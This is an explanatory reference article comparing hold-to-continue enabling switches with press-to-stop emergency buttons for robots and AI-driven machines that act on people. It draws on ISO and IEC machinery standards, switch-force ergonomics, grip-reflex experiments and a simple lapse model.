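# Hold-to-continue and press-to-stop controls for robots and AI agents that act on people

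## Two ways to give a person control of a machine

Anyone in charge of a powered machine needs a way to stop it, and engineers use two basic designs. A hold-to-continue control lets the machine move only while a person keeps pressing or squeezing it. An example is the bar on a lawnmower handle, which cuts the engine when the gardener releases it. A press-to-stop control, such as the red button beside an escalator, leaves the machine running until a person acts to stop it.

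While the person in charge pays attention, both designs give much the same result, and the machine runs and stops when it should. The results differ during a lapse, a moment when that person gives no meaningful signal because they are inattentive, absent or incapacitated. The difference matters most when the machine touches, moves or treats someone (the person acted on), who may or may not be the one operating the control.

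### One arm under each control

A therapist might use a robot arm to bend and straighten a patient's knee after an operation. The therapist could squeeze a switch for as long as the arm should move, or start the arm and stand by with a stop button.

| What happens | Hold-to-continue | Press-to-stop |
|---|---|---|
| The therapist does nothing | The arm never moves | The arm, once started, runs to the end of its program |
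| The therapist lets go and walks off | The arm stops | The arm keeps moving |
| The therapist faints | The arm stops if the hand opens | The arm keeps moving |
| The connection to the control fails | The arm stops, because permission no longer arrives | The arm stops only if the designer arranged for it |

A person who faints may clench the switch instead of letting go. A simple switch gives the same signal when clenched as when held deliberately, so robot makers fit a three-position switch that stops the robot when it is either released or squeezed hard.

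The effect of a lost connection is less obvious. If the stop button works by sending the arm a message to halt, the arm will keep moving when the cable is cut, and the therapist may discover the fault only on pressing the button. Designers avoid this by wiring the button so that current flows through it all the time, and either a press or a broken wire interrupts the current and stops the machine. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) requires something similar for wireless controls in its draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard on designing safe machinery. The machine must stop automatically when it no longer receives correct control signals.

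A common way to meet that requirement is a watchdog, a timer that stops the machine unless it keeps receiving a fresh signal. A well-built press-to-stop system therefore already contains a hold-to-continue element. Because a radio sends the signal automatically, the watchdog shows that the link works but not that the therapist is awake.

### Held switches and pressed buttons

Machinery standards define two kinds of held control. A hold-to-run control starts the machine when a person presses it and stops the machine when they release it. An enabling device must also be held for the machine to move, but a separate command starts the motion.

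ABB's *Product manual* (2018) for one of its large industrial arms describes both kinds of control. The hand-held control unit, called the teach pendant, has an enabling switch. Pressing the switch halfway in turns the motors on, and releasing it turns them off. The hold-to-run function works only in manual mode, in which a person steers the robot directly. ABB also tells anyone who enters the robot's working space to carry the pendant, so that nobody else can take control of the robot without their knowledge.

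Enabling devices are better suited than hold-to-run buttons to machines that choose their own movements. A therapist using a hold-to-run button drives the arm, whereas an enabling switch lets the software choose the movements while the therapist only gives permission, which they can withdraw at any instant.

The best-known press-to-stop control is the emergency stop, which overrides other functions and stays engaged until someone deliberately resets it. The draft of ISO 12100 defines it as a function that a single human action can trigger. The draft also requires someone to reset the stop where it was triggered, and allows the reset only to permit a restart, not to cause one. Without these rules, someone across the hall could reset the stop and restart a robot arm while a patient's leg was still in it.

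A sensor or safety function triggers a protective stop without anyone having to decide, for example when a scanner detects a person too close to the arm. Releasing an enabling switch is harder to classify, because a human hand is involved but the person may not have decided anything. In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, Matthias Umbreit, who sits on ISO's robotics committee, reproduces the official answer that the intended result of the enabling function is a protective stop, so the control system handles a released switch much as it handles a tripped sensor.

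ISO also classifies the controls differently. Enabling devices and hold-to-run controls are protective devices, which are a type of safeguard. The emergency stop is a "complementary" measure, for use alongside safeguards and safe design. In Umbreit's table, the emergency stop is mandatory for industrial robot applications and the enabling function is mandatory only under certain conditions, so the classification shouldn't be read as favoring hold-to-continue. A factory robot in automatic operation normally runs with nobody holding a control, and fences or sensors keep people out of its way.

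When a worker has to open the fence to teach the robot a new task or find a fault, the draft combines both designs. The dangerous parts may move only while someone holds a control, and only under conditions that reduce the risk, such as low speed. Additional measures can include an emergency stop within immediate reach. In other modes too, ISO calls for a separate stop control next to a hold-to-run control wherever people could be harmed if the switch failed to send its stop command on release.

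### What "stop" means

With either design, engineers still have to specify what the machine does after a stop command. They use the three stop categories of IEC 60204-1, the international standard on the electrical equipment of machines. In the definitions reproduced by the motor maker JVL, category 0 removes power from the moving parts at once, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power, and category 2 brings it to a controlled halt but leaves the power on.

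The numbers do not run from better to worse. Universal Robots' *Glossary*, written for users of its robot arms, explains what each stop looks like:

- In a category 0 stop every joint brakes as hard as it can, and the arm may swing off its programmed path.
- In a category 1 stop the arm stays on its path while it slows, and loses power only when it stands still.
- In a category 2 stop the arm holds its position under power, while the safety system checks that it stays put.

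If a patient's leg is strapped to the arm, swinging off the path could matter more than taking slightly longer to stop. But a controlled stop needs a working control system, and Universal Robots uses a category 0 stop when it detects a fault in the safety-related part of that system.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, and JVL notes that the choice depends on a risk assessment of the machine. Category 2 does not qualify because it leaves the drives powered. Every stop should leave the machine in a safe state, meaning one in which it can do no further harm. Standing still without power is usually a safe state for a stationary arm over an empty bench, but not for a machine that falls or drops its load when it loses power.

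### What ISO 10218 covers, and what it leaves out

Robot builders get most of this vocabulary from ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers the robot as an incomplete machine, meaning the arm and its controller as the manufacturer ships them. Part 2 (ISO, 2025) covers the finished application, which includes the arm, its gripper, the workpieces, the task program and the surroundings.

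ISO first published Part 1 in 2006, added Part 2 in 2011 and replaced both with new editions in February 2025. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, Part 1 grew from 50 pages to 95 and Part 2 from 72 to 223. The United States adopted the new text in October 2025. In the European Union, both parts became harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, so a manufacturer who follows them is legally presumed to meet the safety requirements they cover.

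Under the 2011 edition, nearly every safety-related control function had to reach the same grade of reliability, performance level d on a scale from a to e. The new edition sets a default for each function, which a designer may change after a fuller risk assessment. According to IBF Solutions, the default is d for protective stops and for the enabling function, the switch a worker holds, and c, one grade lower, for the emergency stop button. The lower grade for the button makes sense in a factory, where the held switch may be the main thing protecting a worker inside the fence and the button is a backup. It is less useful as a guide for machines on which the button would be the only protection.

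ISO also added a "normal stop", for uses such as shutting down at the end of a shift without dropping the load. Part of its purpose is to get workers to stop using the emergency stop for routine halts. ISO added cybersecurity requirements too, which matter to both designs because an intruder who can forge the permission signal can keep the machine running remotely.

The biggest structural change concerns people and robots working in the same space. Since 2016 a separate document, the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, had dealt with such work, and ISO has now folded most of it into Part 2. The methods it brings are:

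- hand-guided control, in which a worker leads the arm by hand;
- speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows or stops as somebody approaches;
- power and force limiting, which keeps any contact below set limits on force and pressure.

With the merger, ISO dropped the term "collaborative robot" because it considers safety a property of the whole application, not just the arm. For example, an application is dangerous if a gentle arm is holding a knife. The merger may not be final, since Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that ISO/TS 15066 will eventually become a separate standard.

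These factory standards don't cover the knee-bending arm. ISO 10218 applies to workplaces closed to the public, where everyone present is a working adult. It excludes medical uses, healthcare, prosthetics and other aids for people with physical impairments, consumer products, service robots open to the public, and the lifting or transporting of people. These exclusions cover most machines meant to act on a human body. Other standards, including ISO 13482 for personal-care robots, apply to some of the excluded machines. The factory standards still give the most detailed account of how to build either control, but they are meant for settings where contact with a person is usually incidental to the job.

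### What an AI agent adds

A conventional industrial robot follows a task program. An engineer can read the program before the arm moves, trace the arm's path, find where it could trap a hand and put a guard there. The engineer has much less to read with an AI agent, which is software that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal. If a learned policy drives the arm, a neural network turns camera images and instructions into movements that nobody wrote out in advance.

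In Part 2 of ISO 10218, ISO acknowledges that it cannot list every significant hazard even for ordinary industrial applications, because the applications vary so much. People could still examine the one program that a particular robot would run, but they cannot do that when the robot runs a learned policy.

The standards are only starting to address this. The draft of ISO 12100 adds "unintended self-evolving behaviour" of AI to the recognised causes of malfunction, alongside software errors and power faults. DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026) lists 14 September 2026 as the close of public comment on the draft. An earlier ISO technical report (2021) covers machine learning in machinery, but only for systems designed to act within specific limits. *Using Behavior Trees in Risk Assessment* (2025) finds that existing standards lack guidelines for assessing intelligent and collaborative robots. *A Comprehensive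 Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on robots run by large general-purpose AI models and finds that much remains to be studied about preventing incidents and about physical interaction with people.

One engineering method that needs no written path is System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which *Physical AI* (2026) describes. The analyst examines the controllers, the commands they can issue and the feedback they receive, and identifies which commands would be unsafe. The analyst then traces each unsafe command to a cause, such as late feedback or a wrong model of the surroundings, and derives a constraint that blocks it. For the knee arm, "keep bending" is unsafe once the joint has reached its limit, and a slow force sensor could be the cause. The method cannot guarantee that the analyst has thought of everything. *Physical AI* also stresses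 that tests of the learned policy provide evidence about one component, whereas conformity with a standard depends on the complete system under its working conditions.

A human stop control is attractive here because it does not depend on the list. A therapist who sees the arm heading the wrong way can halt it even if no one foresaw that movement. The list still matters when choosing between the designs, because without it no one knows how much harm the machine could do in a minute when nobody is watching.

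### A model of the lapse

A small piece of arithmetic makes that dependence exact. The model is this reference's own and does not come from any standard. It treats time as a series of minutes and uses four quantities:

- e is the chance that the person lapses in a given minute.
- G is the average value of a minute in which the person attends.
- A is the average value of a minute in which the machine runs unattended.
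- S is the value of a minute in which the machine stops without need.

In an attended minute both designs yield G. In a lapse, a press-to-stop machine keeps running and yields A, while a hold-to-continue machine stops and yields S. So the average minute is worth

press-to-stop: (1 − e)G + eA

hold-to-continue: (1 − e)G + eS

The first term is the same in both lines, so subtracting one from the other leaves e(S − A), and holding is better whenever S exceeds A. The lapse rate affects only the size of this difference, so a more attentive operator narrows it but cannot change which design is better.

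Suppose a machine does work worth 1 per minute 99% of the time and is dangerous the other 1%. An attentive person lets it run in the good minutes and stops it in the dangerous ones. A stopped minute is worth 0, so G = 0.99. Suppose also that the person's attention lapses in one minute out of ten, so e = 0.1.

Suppose an unattended dangerous minute does harm of 200. Then A = 0.99 − 0.01 × 200 = −1.01, and press-to-stop is worth 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × (−1.01), or 0.79. If an unneeded stop only wastes the minute, S = 0 and hold-to-continue is worth 0.89. The other two cases each differ from this one by one number.

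| Harm in a dangerous minute | S | A | Press-to-stop | Hold-to-continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | −1.01 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 200 | −2 | −1.01 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

With harm of 50, the machine does more good than damage even when nobody is watching, so stopping it at every lapse loses useful work. In the last row the harm is 200 again, but an unneeded stop now also does damage, as when a machine halts halfway through a task it should finish, so leaving it running does less damage overall.

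If a stop carries no penalty, hold-to-continue is better once the harm exceeds 99. If a stop carries a penalty of 2, the break-even point rises to 299. An engineer with good data on past accidents might be able to tell which side of the break-even point a machine falls on. For a robot under a newly trained policy, the estimate of A could be wrong by enough to put the robot on the wrong side.

The model assumes that both designs have the same lapse rate. There is no strong reason to expect this, and different rates could reverse these results. Squeezing tires the hand, which would raise the rate under hold-to-continue. A person standing by with a button has little to do and may stop paying attention, which would raise the rate under press-to-stop. Doubling the leading design's lapse rate to 0.2 can nearly eliminate its lead or narrowly reverse the result. In the first case, doubling the rate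 for holding lowers its value to 0.792, against 0.790 for pressing. In the second case, doubling the rate for pressing lowers its value to 0.890, against 0.891 for holding.

Holding a control also puts a burden on the person, which the model sets at zero. It occupies a hand, can hurt over a long shift, and ties the person to one machine. In the first case, press-to-stop would be the better control if this burden were above about 0.1 a minute, a tenth of the value the machine produces in a good minute.

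The model also assumes that lapses happen at random. If the therapist is most likely to look away when the patient is in trouble, perhaps to phone for help, then A is worse than the average suggests and the case for hold-to-continue is stronger. The model also assumes that the therapist always releases the switch during a lapse. If the therapist's hand clenches instead, or someone has taped the switch down, the hold-to-continue machine keeps running unattended and yields A, as the press-to-stop machine does.

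## The case for hold-to-continue

A machine usually cannot detect why its operator's signal has stopped. Supporters of hold-to-continue control argue that the machine should stop whether the cause is a faint, a dropped control or a cut cable, because a needless stop normally wastes a little time, while a few seconds of unwanted movement can crush a hand.

They also argue that nobody should be near a moving hazard unless they are choosing to be there at that moment. A worker who pressed a start button ten minutes ago agreed to what the robot was doing then. Since then, the worker may have bent down beside the arm, or a colleague may have walked in. With a held switch, the robot moves only while the worker keeps agreeing to it.

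In 1998, Fukui, Kamino and colleagues set out the engineering side of this argument in *Development of Three-Position Enabling Switch Pursuing Safety Operation*. They worked for IDEC, a Japanese company that makes such switches. They thought Japanese industry relied too much on safety training, and preferred the European approach, in which designers assume that machines will break down and workers will make mistakes, and try to make sure that neither hurts anyone. Designers usually do this by fencing the machine off, or by stopping it when someone opens the gate. Neither method works while a worker is teaching a robot, because the worker has to stand close to it while it moves.

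Fukui and colleagues argue that an emergency stop button is a poor substitute for a held switch in this work, because most people cannot calmly press a button when a robot moves unexpectedly just in front of their face. A worker who is already holding a switch doesn't have to find it or aim for it. Fukui and colleagues give no figures for how often people fail to reach the button, and their employer sold switches. But ISO and the American standards body both came to require this kind of switch for the same work.

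### Where robot standards require it

To teach a robot, a worker uses a hand-held pendant to move the arm to each point in a task and store the position. The worker has to do some of this inside the fence, so ISO requires robot makers to provide manual modes for that work. DGUV's *Industrial robots*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes these modes under the edition of ISO 10218 that preceded the 2025 one.

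| Mode | Fences and other guards | Speed | What the worker holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, reduced speed | May be open | At most 250 mm/s | Enabling switch and hold-to-run control |
| Manual, high speed | May be open | Up to full working speed | Enabling switch and hold-to-run control |
| Automatic | Closed or otherwise working | Set by the program | Nothing |

High-speed manual mode is for testing a program at its real pace. The worker needs a protected place to stand, with at least half a metre between the fence and the robot, and must press an extra button to select the high speed. If nobody presses the enabling switch for more than five minutes, the worker must select the high speed again.

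In the slower mode, the speed limit gives the worker time to stop the robot with the enabling switch. DGUV considers that at 250 mm/s, measured where the tool attaches to the arm, the remaining danger is generally a bump. It advises a lower speed where the arm could crush or shear. ISO also allowed manufacturers to omit safety-grade speed monitoring if the risk assessment supported it, in which case the worker's safety depends on the enabling switch alone.

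Even a working speed limit can miss some movements. *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy* (2002), by Fryman, who directed standards development at the American robot industry's trade association, describes what can happen at a singularity, where two or more of the robot's axes line up. The controller then has an unlimited number of correct ways to reach the next point, and parts of the arm may swing faster than the limit while the tip of the tool stays still. The American standard of 1999 required a robot in teaching mode to stop before such a movement, warn the worker and wait for a response. A held switch is useful against surprises like this because the worker can let go without knowing what caused them.

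Hand guiding is the other main use, with the enabling switch on or near the guiding handle. IDEC's *What is a 3-position enabling switch?* treats teaching as the main application but argues that the switch suits any machine that people must be able to stop quickly. In its car assembly example, a robot carries a heavy seat quickly to the car body and stops beside it, without anyone having to hold the switch. A worker then fits the seat using the guiding handle, and must keep the switch on the handle pressed for as long as they are touching the machine.

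Robot makers still build these switches into their equipment. Universal Robots' *3PETP Installation Guide* (2026) shows a pendant with two enabling buttons on its underside, each marked with the symbol for Freedrive, the company's hand-guiding function. Some robot teaching is also moving to tablet computers. Oishi, Nakano and colleagues report growing demand for mechanical switches on these devices, including safety switches, and note that the weight of the assembled unit is a problem (*Pursuing safety, ANSHIN, and well-being in robot teaching using tablet computers*).

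### Permission from everyone inside

A held switch protects the person holding it, but it may not protect a second worker inside the fence. The person holding the switch may keep the robot moving without seeing that the other is in the way. The standards therefore call for each person to have a switch.

When two or more people with enabling devices are inside the robot's safeguarded space, ISO 10218 allows the robot to move only while all of them hold their switches in the middle position, so any one of them can stop it by letting go. Fukui, Matsumoto and colleagues reproduced this clause in *Ergonomic Necessity of Three-position Enabling Switches in the Safety of Machinery* (2007). The American standard added that only the person teaching the robot may command its movements. IDEC and other makers sell a simple handle with an enabling switch for that person's helper. DGUV advises manufacturers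 to provide a connection for extra switches so that a factory can add them later.

This arrangement comes closest to meeting the principle that nobody should be near a moving hazard without choosing to be. But it covers only people who carry a switch, so a visitor without one has no say in whether the machine moves.

The same ISO clause sets hardware requirements based on the argument about silence. If the safety system loses power, the enabling output must signal a stop. Dropping the device must not cause a fault that lets the robot move. The device must work independently of the other motion controls.

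### How the three-position switch works

People who work with robots often call the enabling switch on a pendant a dead-man switch, because it should stop the machine if the person holding the switch dies or gets caught in the machine. The older type is on when pressed and off when released. Fryman says this design "can truly be a dead man switch", because a person who clenches in fright keeps the contacts closed and the robot keeps moving.

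The three-position switch adds a second way to turn the robot off:

1. At rest the contacts are open and the robot cannot move in manual mode.
2. A light press closes the contacts, and the robot may move if it also receives a command.
3. Letting go, or squeezing past the middle position, opens the contacts and stops the robot.
4. As the hand relaxes after a squeeze, the contacts stay open all the way back to rest.

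The last step keeps a frightened worker from accidentally giving the robot permission to move again. The worker squeezes hard, the robot stops, and the worker loosens their grip. As the button comes back out, it passes through the middle position. If the contacts closed there, the robot would have permission to move, possibly with its arm still against the worker's chest. The contacts therefore stay open until the worker releases the switch completely and presses it again.

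An enabling switch needs a separate start command because people close the switch for ordinary reasons, such as getting a better hold on the pendant. IEC's *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2020), the international standard for these switches, requires that releasing the switch also block any new start command.

The separation can fail. DGUV says the hold-to-run button, which usually gives the command, does not have to meet the same fail-safe requirements as the enabling switch. If a fault leaves the command permanently on, the robot can start as soon as the worker presses the enabling switch. Letting go of the switch would still stop the arm, but the first movement would surprise the worker. DGUV recommends telling workers about this in training.

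*Principles of testing and certification for electromechanical enabling switches and enabling devices* (2016), known as GS-ET-22, describes how DGUV Test, the insurers' certification body, tests these switches. Testers drop a portable switch from a height of one metre, twice from each position in which someone might carry or use it, and the switch must still work afterwards. They also shake and jolt it, but they do not check for brief false signals from the contacts while doing so, because they reason that such a signal cannot start a dangerous movement by itself. This is true as long as the separate command works properly, so a dangerous start would require two faults at once.

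GS-ET-22 also has rules for stopping. The spring that returns the button must be of a proven type, or the maker must add a second channel and monitor the contacts. Moving the button to the squeezed position must force at least one contact open, unless the maker uses an equally safe method. If the switch has its own safety controller, the controller's output contacts must open within 200 milliseconds.

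Some switches lock in the squeezed position until the worker resets them. DGUV Test requires that the lock never engage without an off signal, and that the switch still work if the lock breaks. A switch with a lock still does not count as an emergency stop, although a builder may wire its squeezed contact into the emergency stop circuit.

Many pendants have a button for each hand so that a tired worker can switch hands. ISO requires the robot to stop when the worker fully squeezes either button, whatever the other hand is doing. DGUV Test prefers a circuit that permits motion only when exactly one button is on. A maker who allows motion with both on, for comfort, must point this out in the manual.

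### How hard the worker has to squeeze

A three-position switch works only if people can hold the middle position for hours and still squeeze the switch to its third position when startled. Miyauchi, Fukui and colleagues explain in *Development and its application of Three-Position Enabling Switch considering Safety in Ergonomics* how IDEC chose the forces needed to operate the switch. Teaching a robot can take all day, and as workers concentrate on the robot, they pay less attention to the switch and may loosen or tighten their grip without noticing.

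IDEC therefore made the button light to hold in the middle position, at about 3 newtons (N), roughly the weight of a 300-gram object. Reaching the squeezed position took about 15 N on its first switch and about 25 N on a later version. The wide gap between the two forces keeps a slowly tightening hand from stopping the robot by accident. Both versions also let the button rise by about a millimetre before the contacts open, so loosening the grip slightly doesn't interrupt the work.

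On the first switch, the resistance drops sharply once the finger pushes past the peak, so a person who squeezes that hard pushes the button on until the mechanism forces the contacts apart. IDEC also made the button long enough for several fingers and put two switches behind it, in case one failed.

In *Development of Universal Three-position Enabling Switches to Achieve High Level of Safety*, Kamatani, Watanabe and colleagues give figures for three later IDEC products, all separate handles that a worker grips in one hand.

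| IDEC switch | Force to hold the middle position | Force to reach the squeezed position |
|---|---|---|
| First pendant switch | about 3 N | about 15 N |
| Later pendant switch | about 3 N | about 25 N |
| Original handle | about 12 N | about 46 N |
| Lighter handle | about 4 N | about 30 N |
| Lighter, slimmer handle | about 3 N | about 27 N |

Until 2006 no standard set these forces, and pendant makers found them by trial and error. IDEC pushed for an international standard through a Japanese industry association, with government support. The resulting standard limits the holding force to 10 N and requires at least twice the holding force to reach the squeezed position. These limits apply only to the switch, not the complete handle, which may be why IDEC's original handle can take 12 N to hold. For foot switches, DGUV Test allows up to 25 N to hold and again requires at least double that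 to push through. It also forbids a hood over the pedal, presumably because a hood could trap the foot of someone trying to pull away.

No single pair of forces suits everyone. Kamatani and colleagues cite Japanese data in which men's grip was on average about 17 kg stronger than women's. They asked 42 people to rank the three handles by preference. People with long hands tended to prefer the stiffest handle for its step between the middle and squeezed positions, and the researchers suggest that strong hands can drift past the middle position of a less stiff one. The survey did not test whether people could stop a robot with their preferred handle when frightened.

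The third position makes the switch somewhat harder to use. DGUV says a two-position switch may be more comfortable over a long period, because the worker doesn't have to keep the button at a particular point. Even so, it allows only three-position switches on robots made since February 2007, though it accepts two-position switches on older ones.

### Whether frightened people let go or hold on

The third position is based on the claim that some people in an emergency clench instead of letting go. The best-known statement of this claim is a note in the American robot standard of 1999, ANSI/RIA R15.06. *Operation of enabling switches* quotes the note, which begins "Tests have shown" and gives two reactions, to "release an object, or hold on tighter". The quoted note does not identify the tests.

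Fryman, whose association wrote the standard, refers to "studies and anecdotal information" showing that many people hold an object tighter, especially when it is supposed to protect them, but he names no study. According to Fukui and colleagues' 2007 paper, ISO adopted the American requirement for a three-position switch in its own international robot standard in 2006. The tests behind the American note remained hard to find.

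In their 1998 paper, Fukui and colleagues describe an experiment at the Japanese labour ministry's Research Institute of Industrial Safety. A robot ran through a normal demonstration for as long as a person held down a button. Then, without warning, it lunged at that person. The participants knew that releasing the button would stop the robot, but they did not know that the researchers had set it up so that it could not touch them. Of twenty-odd people, one or two stiffened and kept pressing the button.

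The setup is good because it tests a real surprise with a robot and a held button, but the account of it is thin. Fukui and colleagues knew of the experiment through a private communication from Sugimoto, a researcher at the institute, and they don't report the exact number of participants or how quickly the others let go. If two people out of 25 clenched, that would be 8%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 26%. Fukui and colleagues also don't link the experiment to the note in the American standard, so it is unclear whether it is one of the tests the note refers to.

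Even so, about nine in ten participants apparently let go, which supports the basic idea of a held switch. The rest would have kept a two-position switch on while the robot came at them. Fukui and colleagues expect more people to clench after hours of holding a heavy pendant, but they present this as a reasonable guess, not a finding. One or two in twenty is also fewer than Fryman's "many people" suggests.

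*Analysis of human grip strength in physical Human Robot Interaction* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2015) provides independent evidence. Participants held the handle of a robotic arm support and guided a laser spot along a path, imitating grit blasting. At intervals the robot pushed hard away from the path. A pressure sensor around the handle showed that participants tightened their grip about 0.2 seconds before they pushed back. The researchers conclude that the body reacted before the person consciously acted.

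This experiment is limited evidence too. Tran and colleagues do not give the number of participants, and they illustrate the effect with a sample recording they call typical. Participants had to bring the laser back to the path, so letting go would have meant failing the task. The handle also moved in their hands, and people automatically grip an object harder when it starts to slip. The result is therefore most relevant to hand guiding, where the switch may be on a handle attached to the arm. A pendant is separate from the arm, so a sudden movement of the arm does not pull on it.

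Neither experiment shows that a frightened person squeezes hard enough to switch off the robot. Fukui and colleagues report no force for the people who kept pressing. Tran and colleagues recorded the pressure as a voltage, which cannot be compared directly with the 15 or 25 N needed. Someone who freezes without changing their grip would leave a three-position switch on.

The evidence on how often people clench is weak, but the case for the third position doesn't depend on a precise rate. If even 1% of people clench, a two-position switch keeps the machine running when they need it to stop. The third position addresses this and has minor drawbacks, a slightly less comfortable button and an occasional accidental stop. A designer relying on the squeeze alone to stop the machine, for instance because the operator's hand has to stay on a handle, would need much better data.

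### A held switch does not prove attention

The main objection to hold-to-continue control is that a person can hold the switch without paying attention. They may be reading a message, talking to a colleague or looking at the wrong part of the robot. ABB's *Safety manual for robot* (2020) makes the person with the enabling device responsible for watching the area for hazards, but the device cannot check that they do.

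The design of the switch makes this worse. IDEC chose a light holding force because workers stop thinking about the switch during a long day. But the easier a switch is to hold without thinking, the less you can tell from the holding about where the person's attention is. A stiffer switch would not help much, because it would be harder to hold but would not make anyone look at the robot.

Supporters can reply that the switch depends more on reflex than on steady attention. Kamatani and colleagues write that a person presses an emergency stop deliberately, after recognising a danger, whereas an enabling switch can stop the machine through an unconscious reaction. A worker who is daydreaming when the arm brushes their shoulder will probably flinch, and that may be enough to stop it. An unpressed emergency stop button doesn't show that anyone is paying attention either, or even that anyone is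 there.

The model of the lapse shows how much of the objection survives this reply. Suppose that the hand releases or squeezes the switch in only a share r of lapses, and that in the rest the machine runs on unattended. The advantage of hold-to-continue over press-to-stop then becomes

e × r × (S − A)

where e is still the lapse rate, and S and A are the values of a stopped minute and an unattended one. In the first worked case, with e = 0.1, S = 0 and A = −1.01, the advantage is about 0.10 a minute if the hand always reacts. If it reacts in one lapse out of ten, the advantage is about 0.01.

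A low r therefore reduces the benefit of holding but does not reverse it. The burden of holding can reverse it, because the worker bears that burden every minute, whether or not the hand would react in a lapse. A change in behaviour can also reverse it. If a supervisor takes the held switch as proof that someone is watching, and removes a fence or gives the worker a second task, lapses become more frequent or more dangerous.

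The value of r also depends on who is in danger. A worker teaching a robot has the arm in front of their own face and is likely to flinch if something goes wrong. A therapist holding the switch for a patient's knee machine may see nothing alarming until the patient cries out, and a therapist who is looking away may keep holding it. The reflex argument is much weaker in this case, because reflex protects the patient only if the patient has a switch too.

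## The case for press-to-stop

Supporters of press-to-stop control also start from the case of the therapist who looks away, and conclude that protection that has to work every second shouldn't depend on a person's hand or attention. Sensors should slow a robot arm when someone comes close, and built-in limits should keep it from pushing hard enough to injure anyone it touches. The stop button is then for dangers the designer didn't foresee, and anyone in the room can press it.

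This proposal differs from putting a red button on a powerful machine and telling a person to watch it. Safety engineers reject that arrangement too.

In the model of the lapse, sensors and limits raise A, the value of a minute in which the machine runs unattended. Hold-to-continue came out ahead in the first worked case, where a dangerous minute did harm of 200. If built-in protection prevents a share c of the harm, A becomes

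0.99 − 0.01 × 200 × (1 − c)

Once c passes about 0.5, A is greater than the value of a stopped minute, which is zero in that case, and press-to-stop is the better design. If the harm is 10,000 instead of 200, c has to pass 0.99. The protection can therefore be fairly crude if the machine might bruise someone, but it must almost never fail if the machine might kill.

### Why the emergency stop is only a reserve

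ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), or ISO 13850, sets the rules for emergency stops. An emergency stop must work at all times and must not interfere with other protection, such as the release of a trapped person. Designers may not use it in place of safeguards. ISO (1996) had already described the emergency stop as a backup for use when, for example, something else fails.

According to Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* for its arms, the emergency stop is "not to be used for safeguarding because it requires a manual action". Someone has to notice the danger, decide that it is serious, reach the button and press it before the arm reaches the person in danger. If a bystander notices in time in 90% of emergencies, and reaches the button in time in 90% of those, nobody stops the arm in time in the remaining 19% of emergencies.

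The electronics are reliable enough. Universal Robots rates each function in the table, including the emergency stop, at fewer than 1.8 dangerous failures in ten million hours, or about one in 630 years of continuous running. That figure covers only the robot's own equipment, not the person who has to press the button.

ISO tries to make the decision to press an emergency stop easy. Its standard requires designers to build the stop so that nobody has to think about its effects before pressing it. That is only reasonable if the stop creates no new danger, which the standard also requires. The standard does not apply to hand-held or hand-operated machines, or to machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

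As a backup, a stop button has an advantage over a held switch because people who have no part in the job can use it. Even a visitor without an enabling device can hit a red button on the wall. The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation applies this idea to machines with several control positions. Using one position must lock out the others, except for stop controls and emergency stops, so anyone at a control position can stop the machine even though only one person at a time can drive it. Beside the knee-bending arm, that could include the patient and a relative in the next chair.

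### Protection that works without anyone

Most of the functions in the Universal Robots table need no human action. The builder of the application sets the limits, and the arm slows or stops when it would otherwise exceed one.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it does for a person nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position | How far each joint can turn | Keeps the arm within a set range of movement |
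| Safety planes | Where the tool and elbow can go | Keeps them out of areas that people use |
| Speed | How fast the joints, tool and elbow can move | Reduces the energy of a collision |
| Momentum | The momentum of the whole arm | Softens a brief blow |
| Force | How hard the tool and elbow can push | Limits squeezing |
| Stopping time and distance | Any motion from which the arm could not stop in time | Keeps the stop short enough to be useful |

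Builders use these functions in two main ways when people and robots share a space. Speed and separation monitoring keeps them apart, for instance with a laser scanner (Shida 2026, *What evolving robot standards mean for implementations of cobots*). Power and force limiting keeps any contact harmless.

With an arm like those of Universal Robots, a builder could set up speed and separation monitoring as follows:

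1. While the area is empty, the arm works at full speed.
2. When someone enters an outer zone, the scanner signals the arm, which switches to lower limits on speed and force within half a second.
3. When the person enters an inner zone, the scanner triggers a protective stop, which leaves the arm under power.
4. When the person leaves, the arm can carry on from where it stopped. The builder can require someone to press a reset first.

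The zones must be large enough for the robot to stop before the person reaches it, so their size depends on how fast the robot and the person move and how long the robot takes to stop.

None of this requires anyone's attention. The scanner works as well at the end of a night shift as at the start, and it protects a cleaner who has never heard of it. Stops are also less disruptive because the robot can resume without a restart, so a builder can set them to trigger early.

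ISO accepts part of this argument in its robot rules. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 adds Class I, for very weak robots that have a moving mass of at most 10 kg, exert at most 50 newtons (N) and move at no more than 250 mm/s. According to Shida, Class I robots can do some work alongside people with no added safety features. Only the stronger Class II robots must have a three-position enabling switch on the pendant. For Class I, the builder decides after a risk assessment. Shida still recommends the switch when a worker uses a pendant to move a Class I robot during maintenance or fault-finding. Shida markets safety products for the switch maker IDEC, but the advice is sensible because workers doing maintenance often put their hands where the designer didn't expect.

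### Clamped hands and free arms

Power and force limiting allows contact, and how much is acceptable depends on whether the person can move away. ISO distinguishes two cases, according to IBF Solutions. In quasi-static contact, the robot clamps part of the body, such as a hand against a table. In transient contact, the robot pushes a part that is free to move, such as an upper arm.

When a robot hits an arm that is free to move, the arm gives way and the contact ends in a fraction of a second. The severity of the blow depends mainly on the mass and speed of the robot's moving parts, so Universal Robots recommends its momentum limit for this case. If the robot clamps a hand, its motors keep pressing until it stops or backs off. The force they can sustain then matters more, and the tissue bears the load for longer. In the older specification, ISO/TS 15066, the limits for free contact were twice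 those for clamping on most parts of the body.

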